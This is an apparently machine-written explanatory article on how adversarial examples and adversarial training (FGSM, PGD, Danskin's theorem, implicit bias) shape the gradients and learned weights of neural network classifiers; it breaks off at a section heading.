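# How adversarial examples affect the training dynamics and learned parameters of neural networks

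## What are adversarial examples, and how do they enter training?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to raise a machine-learning model's error, usually enough that the model gives a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a network had classified correctly. A person sees no difference, but the network now puts the photograph in another class, often with high confidence. Researchers first studied such inputs as attacks on finished models. They soon began training networks on them too, which changes the weights the networks learn. Most of the evidence on how the weights differ comes from image classifiers and from simple models that can be analyzed exactly.

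### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights and written together as $\theta$. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes supervised learning as a distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input $x$, such as an image, and its label $y$, together with a loss function and a class of candidate functions. In deep learning, the candidate functions are these layered networks.

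The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a single number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Its gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists a slope for every weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way against its slope, averaged over the $n$ training examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i)$$

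Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaging over the whole training set at every step is slow, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the average from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. A large network can memorise its training examples, so low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. The usual check is accuracy on test data, which is not used in training.

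Many studies in this field use MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The network receives a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

### The perturbation and its budget

The same loss also has a gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel changes while the weights stay fixed. An attacker changes the image in the direction of $\nabla_x L$ to increase the loss, whereas training uses $\nabla_\theta L$ to adjust the weights and reduce it.

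The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$, producing the adversarial example $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum allowed size of $\delta$, as measured by a chosen norm. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of $\delta$.

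A perturbation budget means little without its norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys CIFAR-10 models at the two customary budgets, 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Under the first, an attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. Under the second, the attacker can change only one number by half its range, or spread the change evenly at about 2.3 steps per number.

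### From the first attacks to PGD

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on networks from small digit classifiers to large image-recognition models. Random noise did far less damage. A classifier still got 51% of digits right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, whereas adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

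They also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Of the examples built against a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled one with layers of 100 units, while 6.6% of those built against the smaller network fooled the larger one. Random noise of larger size fooled neither network. Some examples transferred even when the two networks shared no training images, so the perturbations could not be accidents of one training run.

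In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In a linear model with score $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top \delta$ to the score. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can match the sign of every $\delta_j$ to the sign of $w_j$, so that every change raises the score. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For 3,072 inputs, weights all of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.017.

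A network has no single weight vector to copy signs from, but it has a local slope, $\nabla_x L$. Putting that slope in place of $w$ gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every coordinate by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs a computationally intensive search. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

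FGSM's success does not prove that the linear explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region, but the paper found that they do not. This alone would be weak evidence against the explanation, because a function can bend slightly many times and stay nearly straight. But the paper also found significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation.

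If the loss does bend within the budget, a single large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it in the form now usual:

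$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack takes a small sign step, uses the operator $\Pi_\varepsilon$ to bring the result back inside the budget if it has left, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats. The attack's step size $\alpha$ is separate from the learning rate $\eta$. On CIFAR-10, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a common current setting of 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The steps could cover 20/255 in total, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and then move along it.

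PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how far short it might fall, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks that rely on input gradients would do little better.

### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues already trained on adversarial examples, mixing a pool of them into the MNIST training set and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size that used only weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Error improved only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images.

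FGSM was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, and error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, moving each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, and error on FGSM examples was still 86.2%. The benefit came from the direction of the perturbations, since their size was the same in both cases.

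Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal as one optimisation problem. For a finite training set it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation of each example that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. This problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training alternates between the two parts. For each minibatch, it runs PGD against the current weights and replaces every image with its adversarial version, keeping the correct label. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered images. With 10 PGD steps, each update requires 11 gradient calculations, compared with one in standard training, which uses only unaltered examples.

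In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) points out that each SGD update in adversarial training depends on the current weights, the sampled data point and the perturbation of that point. The perturbation itself depends on the weights, so the perturbed version of an image changes as the network trains.

### What adversarial training buys, and what it costs

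Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Robust accuracy is usually measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted models and notes where stronger attacks have since lowered the result. One CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% after further attacks.

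The table gives CIFAR-10 figures at a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The mean comes from Bunzel and the other rows from RobustBench.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Mean of 98 robust models | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| Highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

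The model in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. The paper estimates that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, even to humans.

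In Bunzel's comparison, robust models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. Bunzel could find such a match for 96 of the 98 robust models. The best standard model reaches 99.5% accuracy on ordinary images, but that figure reflects its design as well as its training. One explanation for the gap, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits to Ilyas and colleagues, is that standard networks gain accuracy from non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Longer training does not reliably improve robustness. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines while the training loss keeps falling.

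### Three ways to meet an adversarial example

Evidence about adversarial examples and weights comes from three different situations, and a finding from one need not hold in another.

In adversarial training, the examples change as the network's weights change. Each update responds to the network's current weaknesses, and the next attack then searches the updated network for new ones. Each example keeps its original label, which counts as correct by convention even for the occasional image that the perturbation has made ambiguous.

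Adversarial examples can also be a fixed part of the training data, computed once, perhaps against another network, and stored alongside ordinary images. Because the weights keep changing during training, a stored example may soon stop being adversarial for the network. If it was computed against another network, it may never have been adversarial for this one, since examples transferred only partially between networks in Szegedy and colleagues' tests. The effect of a stored example depends heavily on its label. A correct label provides evidence that the added pattern should not affect the answer, while a wrong label provides evidence that the pattern belongs to the wrong class. Planting such data to damage a model is called data poisoning.

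Standard training uses no adversarial examples, but the resulting model can still be vulnerable to them. The standard model in the table misclassifies every attacked image. Its vulnerability must come from the ordinary training images, the architecture and the training procedure. Here, adversarial examples are used only to test the model, so they provide information about its weights without changing them.

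We then need to find out both how one adversarial example changes the weights and what the combined effect of many is. The combined effect can't be worked out from the size of one change alone, because it also depends on whether the changes line up, and FGSM relies on the same arithmetic. A thousand changes of equal size add up to a thousand times one change if they all point in the same direction, but to only about 32 times one change if their directions are random.

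## How does an adversarial example change a single gradient step?

In adversarial training, the perturbation depends on the weights, so changing the weights slightly would also change the attack slightly. In most circumstances, treating the perturbation as fixed still gives the correct gradient.

### Danskin's theorem

Write the worst-case loss on one example as a function of the weights alone:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

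Training needs the slope of $\varphi$. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation theory from the 1960s, supplies it. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, and the gradient of the loss varies continuously, then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

with $\delta^*$ treated as a constant. So one finds the worst perturbation, freezes it, and differentiates as though the attacked image had come from the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives this as the justification for adversarial training. The procedure never has to differentiate through the attack, which with 10 PGD steps would mean differentiating through 10 gradient calculations.

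The reason is that $\delta^*$ is already the attacker's best choice. A change in the weights affects $\varphi$ both directly and by shifting $\delta^*$. If $\delta^*$ lies inside the budget, the loss is flat in $\delta$ there, so a small shift makes no first-order difference. If it lies on the edge, the loss would still rise further out, but the budget prevents $\delta^*$ from moving there. Under a maximum-norm budget, $\delta^*$ often sits in a corner of the allowed box, and a small change in the weights does not move it at all.

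Treating the attack as fixed gives exact first derivatives, but second derivatives generally also depend on how the attack changes with the network's parameters. Feng and Paudice still hold the attacked images fixed when they measure the curvature of the loss during adversarial training, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation.

### One step in a linear model

In a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y w^\top x})$. As in the linear argument behind FGSM, an attacker with a maximum-norm budget does most damage by moving every input by the full $\varepsilon$. The direction that lowers the margin is against the sign of the input's weight when $y = 1$, and with it when $y = -1$. Either way the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$,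 where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The inner maximisation therefore has an exact solution, which Feng and Paudice take as their starting point:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y w^\top x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1}\big)$$

Gradient descent moves the weights along the negative gradient, which is

$$p\,\big(y\,x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}}$$

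Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label on the attacked input. The bracket is $y$ times the attacked input, as Danskin's theorem requires.

Suppose an example has one strong feature and one weak one, $x = (2, 0.1)$, with label $y = 1$. The weights are $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 0.1) | (1.8, −0.1) |
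| Margin | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the wrong label, $p$ | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Update direction | (0.518, 0.026) | (0.539, −0.030) |

The strong feature's weight still grows, slightly faster than before, but the weak feature's weight now shrinks. The attack makes the example harder, which raises $p$ and scales the whole update by 1.16. It also subtracts $p\,\varepsilon$, about 0.060, from the update to each positive weight. Before this subtraction, the strong weight's update is 0.599, so it stays positive. The weak weight's update is only 0.030, so it becomes negative.

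Because $p$ is always positive, the direction of each weight's change depends only on the bracket. In this model, a positive weight grows if $y\,x_j$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ and shrinks if it is smaller. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of a feature of size 0.1, and the update reduces the model's reliance on that feature. The effect over many steps is less simple. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

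The increase in $p$ can be proportionally much larger when the model already classifies the example confidently. With weights of $(5, 5)$, the same attack lowers the margin from 10.5 to 8.5 and multiplies $p$ by 7.4. The adversarial update is then more than six times as long as the clean one, though both are tiny. In a related result for deep networks, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training produces gradients with larger norm and variance than standard training. They argue that the extra variance slows momentum SGD, the usual optimiser, and they propose regulating how much each example contributes to the minibatch average.

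### How the pull differs from weight decay

The adversarial term resembles weight decay in that it subtracts something from every weight. Weight decay usually adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss, which subtracts $\lambda w$ from each update direction. The adversarial term is closer to the variant that penalises $\|w\|_1$, since that pulls on large and small weights equally. But a weight penalty is added to the loss as a separate term and acts regardless of the example, whereas the adversarial term is inside the loss, next to the margin, so its strength depends on how well the model does on that example.

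The pull on each weight was 0.060 at weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$, but it is about 0.00004 at $(5, 5)$, because the model assigns almost no probability to the wrong class on the attacked example. Ordinary weight decay would become ten times stronger over the same range. On an example that the model gets badly wrong under attack, $p$ approaches 1 and the pull levels off at $\varepsilon$. The total pull in a minibatch therefore comes mostly from the examples with the smallest margins under attack.

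The pull shrinks in absolute size but not relative to the push from the same example, because both carry the factor $p$. The weak weight's update therefore stays negative however confident the model becomes. With weight decay, $\lambda$ stays constant while the pushes from the data shrink, so the decay eventually outweighs them and even the strong weight stops growing.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) derives the gradient for the exponential loss. It has the same bracket as the gradient for the logistic loss, but multiplied by the example's attacked loss instead of $p$. The derivation also covers other norms. Under a Euclidean budget, the pull points along $w/\|w\|_2$, so it is nine times as strong on a weight of 0.9 as on a weight of 0.1. Under a maximum-norm budget, the pull on both weights is the same, which is a far larger fraction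 of the small weight. The choice of norm therefore determines how the pull is distributed across the weights, regardless of the size of the budget.

### Ties, zero weights and inexact attacks

If the weak weight shrinks to zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing that input, because every value of $\delta_2$ between −0.2 and 0.2 gives the same loss. The worst-case loss has a kink where the weight is zero, like the point of a V, so it has no single gradient there.

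Danskin's theorem still covers this case, but in a weaker form. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, the rate at which $\varphi$ changes along a direction $h$ is the largest of their separate rates:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \text{ties}} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

A small step is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every perturbation tied for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues made the stronger claim, in a corollary, that the negative gradient at any single maximiser, if it is not zero, is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the positive gradient. If the worst-case loss were smooth, it would then fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

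*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a gradient step on a worst-case perturbation increases the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, gives a one-line version in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes $\theta$ negative and increases $|\theta|$.

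That example sits at the minimum, where no step could have helped, but the same failure can occur away from the minimum. Suppose the strong feature keeps its weight of 0.5 and we add 150 weak features, each with value 0.1 and weight zero. An attack may return $\delta = +0.2$ on every weak input, since nothing there affects the loss. The weak inputs then become 0.3, and the update increases their weights in proportion. After a step of size $t$, the change in the strong weight adds $1.8 \times 1.8\,t = 3.24\,t$ to the worst-case margin. But the attacker can now change every weak input to −0.1, which subtracts $150 \times 0.3 \times 0.1\,t = 4.5\,t$. The worst-case loss therefore rises however small the step, although raising the strong weight alone would have lowered it. A perturbation of −0.1 on each weak input gives the same loss before the step and would have produced that better update.

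The best direction thus depends on the whole set of maximisers, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in its account of the counterexample. That set can be infinite, but Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite number of maximisers.

Ties do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) both state a convex version of the theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches the function at the current point and never rises above it. A subgradient step can raise the loss, as in the example with 150 weak features, but a small enough step still brings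 the weights closer to a minimiser. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not apply.

Feng and Paudice use the convention that a weight of exactly zero receives no pull, which is also the default in the software library PyTorch. Under this convention, a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero takes the same first step in adversarial training as in clean training.

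Near-ties may matter more in deep networks, where very different perturbations of one image can raise the loss by almost the same amount, as Mądry and colleagues showed with PGD restarts. Cevher also reports that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. If one perturbation raises the loss only slightly more than the others, the theorem holds, but perhaps only for a step so small that none of the others becomes the worst.

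The evidence on whether this harms training is mixed. Latorre and colleagues report that DDi is more stable than PGD training and gives a steeper early rise in robustness on CIFAR-10. According to the fuller abstract of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, the gain came in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's outputs. PGD training still performed better on the more usual networks with batch normalisation and ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

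PGD also doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, so Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply even without ties. Mądry and colleagues respond that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the theorem holds for an attacker confined to that set. This guarantees progress against the attack PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum. In practice, the loss on PGD examples fell consistently during Mądry and colleagues' training runs, which is the main reason to trust the procedure on deep networks.

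### Euclidean perturbations and least squares

Sabelli works out the dynamics of adversarial training under a Euclidean budget for models whose output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are random draws from one or two Gaussian distributions, and every SGD step uses a fresh draw. A Euclidean perturbation can shift the score $w^\top x$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so here too the worst case has an exact form. With $d$ inputs, a convex loss $f$ of the score and no other regularisation, the update is

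$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\eta}{d}\, f'\big(w_k^\top x + s\,\varepsilon\|w_k\|\big)\Big(x + s\,\varepsilon \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\Big)$$

where $s$ is +1 or −1, whichever gives the larger loss. The formula has no meaning at $w = 0$, so training must start from non-zero weights. Sabelli's analysis also stops at the first moment when Danskin's theorem fails.

Least squares shows what the perturbation does. Let $r$ be the clean error, the score minus its target, and let the loss be half its square. The attacker pushes the score further from the target on whichever side it already lies, so $s$ is the sign of $r$. Multiplying out the gradient for one example gives four terms:

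$$r\,x \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\|w\|\,x \;+\; \varepsilon\,|r|\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} \;+\; \varepsilon^2 w$$

The term $r\,x$ is the clean gradient. The second term points in the same direction, so it acts like a higher learning rate. The last two point along $w$, so the update shrinks the weights just as weight decay on $\|w\|_2^2$ (a ridge penalty) would.

Averaged over Gaussian inputs from a single class, the correspondence becomes exact for the mean direction of travel. Adversarial least squares then follows the standard gradient with an effective learning rate and an effective ridge penalty:

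$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,(1 + \kappa\varepsilon q), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \kappa\varepsilon/q}{1 + \kappa\varepsilon q}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

For a given $\varepsilon$, the effective learning rate and ridge penalty depend only on $q$, the length of the weight vector divided by the root-mean-square clean error. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, the learning rate is almost unchanged and the ridge penalty is about 1.61. If $q = 10$, the learning rate is 2.6 times its nominal value and the penalty is about 0.02. So when training starts with small weights and a poor fit, adversarial training shrinks the weights heavily at first, then fits the data faster as the error falls.

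The equivalence is only approximate for the random part of SGD. Sabelli proves that, when the number of inputs is large, the risk and the squared length of the weights stay within a constant times $\varepsilon^2(\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi)$ of those for ridge regression with adaptive settings. The constant depends on the length of training but not on the number of inputs, and the proof assumes that the errors and weights stay within fixed bounds.

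Unlike the pull in the logistic model, this shrinkage never vanishes. The product $\eta_{\text{eff}}\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ cannot fall below $\eta\varepsilon^2$. A classifier can put an example so far on the correct side of the decision boundary that the attack has little effect, but in regression the attacker can always move a perfect prediction away from its target by $\varepsilon\|w\|$.

This leftover error also affects the choice of learning rate. In standard least squares without label noise, every constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights closer to the solution at each step, in the limit of many inputs. The steps shrink to zero because each example's error does. With adversarial examples, the steps don't die out, because individual examples keep producing sizeable gradients that cancel only on average. Sabelli shows that the largest safe learning rate falls to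 zero at the minimiser of the adversarial risk, so no constant rate guarantees steady descent towards it. A suitable decreasing schedule can achieve steady descent, but the ideal schedule depends on the unknown solution. Feng and Paudice find a comparable problem in logistic regression under a maximum-norm budget, where for any budget there are datasets on which full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate raises the adversarial loss infinitely often.

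### Deep networks: the mixed derivative

A deep network has no closed formula for its worst-case loss. For a small perturbation, one can instead expand the gradient around the clean input:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \nabla^2_{\theta x} L(\theta, x, y)\,\delta$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta x} L$ is a table with one row for each weight and one column for each input coordinate. Each entry measures how much the loss's slope in that weight changes when that coordinate changes. The adversarial gradient is thus the clean gradient plus a correction, which is large for weights whose slopes are sensitive to the particular pixels that the attack alters. For a CIFAR-10 network, the table would have 3,072 columns and often millions of rows, but it does not need to be written out, because its product with $\delta$ is the gradient,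 with respect to the weights, of the single number $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$ with $\delta$ held fixed. The same derivative appears in formulas for the influence of a single training example.

In the worked example, this approximation gives an update direction of (0.543, −0.022), while the exact direction is (0.539, −0.030). The approximation has the correct signs but understates the weak weight's decline by about a quarter.

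The expansion also connects adversarial training to a simpler idea, penalising a network for having steep input gradients. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, the worst perturbation under a maximum-norm budget would be the FGSM one, as Zhao sets out, and it would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Inserting $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ into the expansion gives

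$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1\Big]$$

To first order, an adversarial step is a clean step on a loss with an added penalty for sensitivity to the input. Under a Euclidean budget, the penalty uses the Euclidean norm of the input gradient instead of the $\ell_1$ norm. For the linear classifier, $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ equals the clean probability of the wrong label times $\|w\|_1$, so the penalty includes the same pull on the weights. This pull again weakens as the example becomes well classified.

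A penalty can also replace the search for an attack. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises the network's response to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ along a fixed set of directions, those the network amplifies most. It finds these directions from the pattern of active units, without computing input gradients. This removes the search, which accounts for all of the extra computation in adversarial training, but the penalty covers only the chosen directions.

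### Where the first-order picture breaks down

For the expansion to be accurate in the linear classifier, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the amount by which the attack shifts the score, must be small, and a small $\varepsilon$ alone does not guarantee this. With weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$, the shift is 0.2 and the approximation is tolerably accurate. With weights of $(5, 5)$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the shift is 2, and the approximation predicts that the weak feature's weight will grow when it actually shrinks. The logistic loss curves too sharply over that distance for a linear approximation to be accurate.

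In a network with ReLU activations, the mixed derivative at the clean image describes only the region of input space in which the same units stay active. The 2019 test of the linear explanation found that FGSM images generally lie outside that region. Some units therefore switch on or off between the clean image and the FGSM image, which makes the derivative jump.

Mądry and colleagues found that at small perturbation budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, but not at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A wide network they trained on FGSM examples at that budget classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under a seven-step PGD attack. A network of the same design trained on PGD examples scored 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under PGD. FGSM training assumes linearity only to choose the perturbation and then computes the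 true gradient at the attacked image, whereas the input-gradient penalty assumes linearity in both steps.

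## Where does adversarial training take the weights over many steps?

When a model can classify its whole training set correctly, many settings of the weights give a low loss, and the training algorithm determines which of them the model reaches. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias. Theorists have worked out the implicit bias of both standard and adversarial training for linear classifiers. For deep networks, most of the evidence comes from experiments on the shape of the loss around the path that training takes.

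### The max-margin direction

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$, so doubling its weights changes the loss but not the predictions. If every training point is on the correct side of the boundary, scaling up the weights increases every margin and brings the logistic loss closer to zero, which it never reaches. Gradient descent therefore increases $\|w\|_2$ without bound, and only the direction $w/\|w\|_2$ can converge.

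In standard training, the direction of the weights settles on the max-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible, in Euclidean distance, from the nearest training point. This happens because each point's contribution to the update is scaled by $p$, the probability of the wrong label, which is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$ for a confident model. A point with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much as a similar point with a margin of 12. Once the weights have doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually nearly all of the update comes from the nearest points, and the weights line up with a weighted sum of them.

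The same thing happens in adversarial training, but to the attacked points. A maximum-norm attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the weights tend to the robust max-margin direction:

$$u(\varepsilon) = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \; \min_i \; \big(y_i\, w^\top x_i - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big)$$

Feng and Paudice give an example with two data points, $x_1 = (1/2, 1/4)$ and $x_2 = (1/2, 1/2)$, both labelled 1, and an attack budget of 1/4. In standard training, $x_1$ ends up with the smaller margin, so the weights line up with its direction, (0.894, 0.447). In adversarial training with positive weights, the attack subtracts 1/4 from every coordinate, which turns $x_1$ into (1/4, 0) and $x_2$ into (1/4, 1/4). The attacked $x_1$ still has the smaller margin, but its second coordinate is now 0, so it no longer affects the second weight, and the direction of the weights tends to (1, 0).

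Smaller budgets give directions in between. The table adds a budget of 1/8 to the two cases and shows the smallest margin for weights of length 1. The last column gives the largest maximum-norm budget at which the direction still classifies both points correctly.

| Training budget | Limiting direction | Smallest clean margin | Smallest margin under an attack of 1/4 | Largest budget withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
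| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| 1/8 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.553 | 0.237 | 0.438 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The clean margin falls as the robust one rises, because spreading weight over both inputs uses more of the data but also lets the attacker reduce the margin more. Any training budget between 1/4 and 1/2 also leads to (1, 0). Above 1/2, the attack can reverse the first input of both points, so no weight direction classifies both correctly under attack, and the best weights are zero. Li, Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold for the exponential loss in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. The adversarial loss has no finite minimiser below the threshold and exactly one above it, which is also the minimiser for standard training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights.

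The middle row shows that implicit bias can reduce robustness. Both (0.949, 0.316) and (1, 0) bring the adversarial loss at a budget of 1/8 to zero as the weights lengthen, but plain gradient descent converges to (1, 0), which fails sooner as attacks get stronger. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, ask which kind of regularisation suits a linear model for a given set of perturbations. They show that implicit bias, from either the optimisation algorithm or the architecture, can significantly affect the trained model's robustness. They tested their predictions in simulations and also studied the effect in deep networks. Another optimiser working on the same adversarial loss for these two points therefore need not converge to (1, 0).

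The direction the weights approach also depends on the norm that bounds the attack. A Euclidean attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which is the same for all weight vectors of length 1, so it doesn't change which direction has the largest margin. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training with a small enough Euclidean budget tends to the same direction as standard training.

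### How quickly the direction settles

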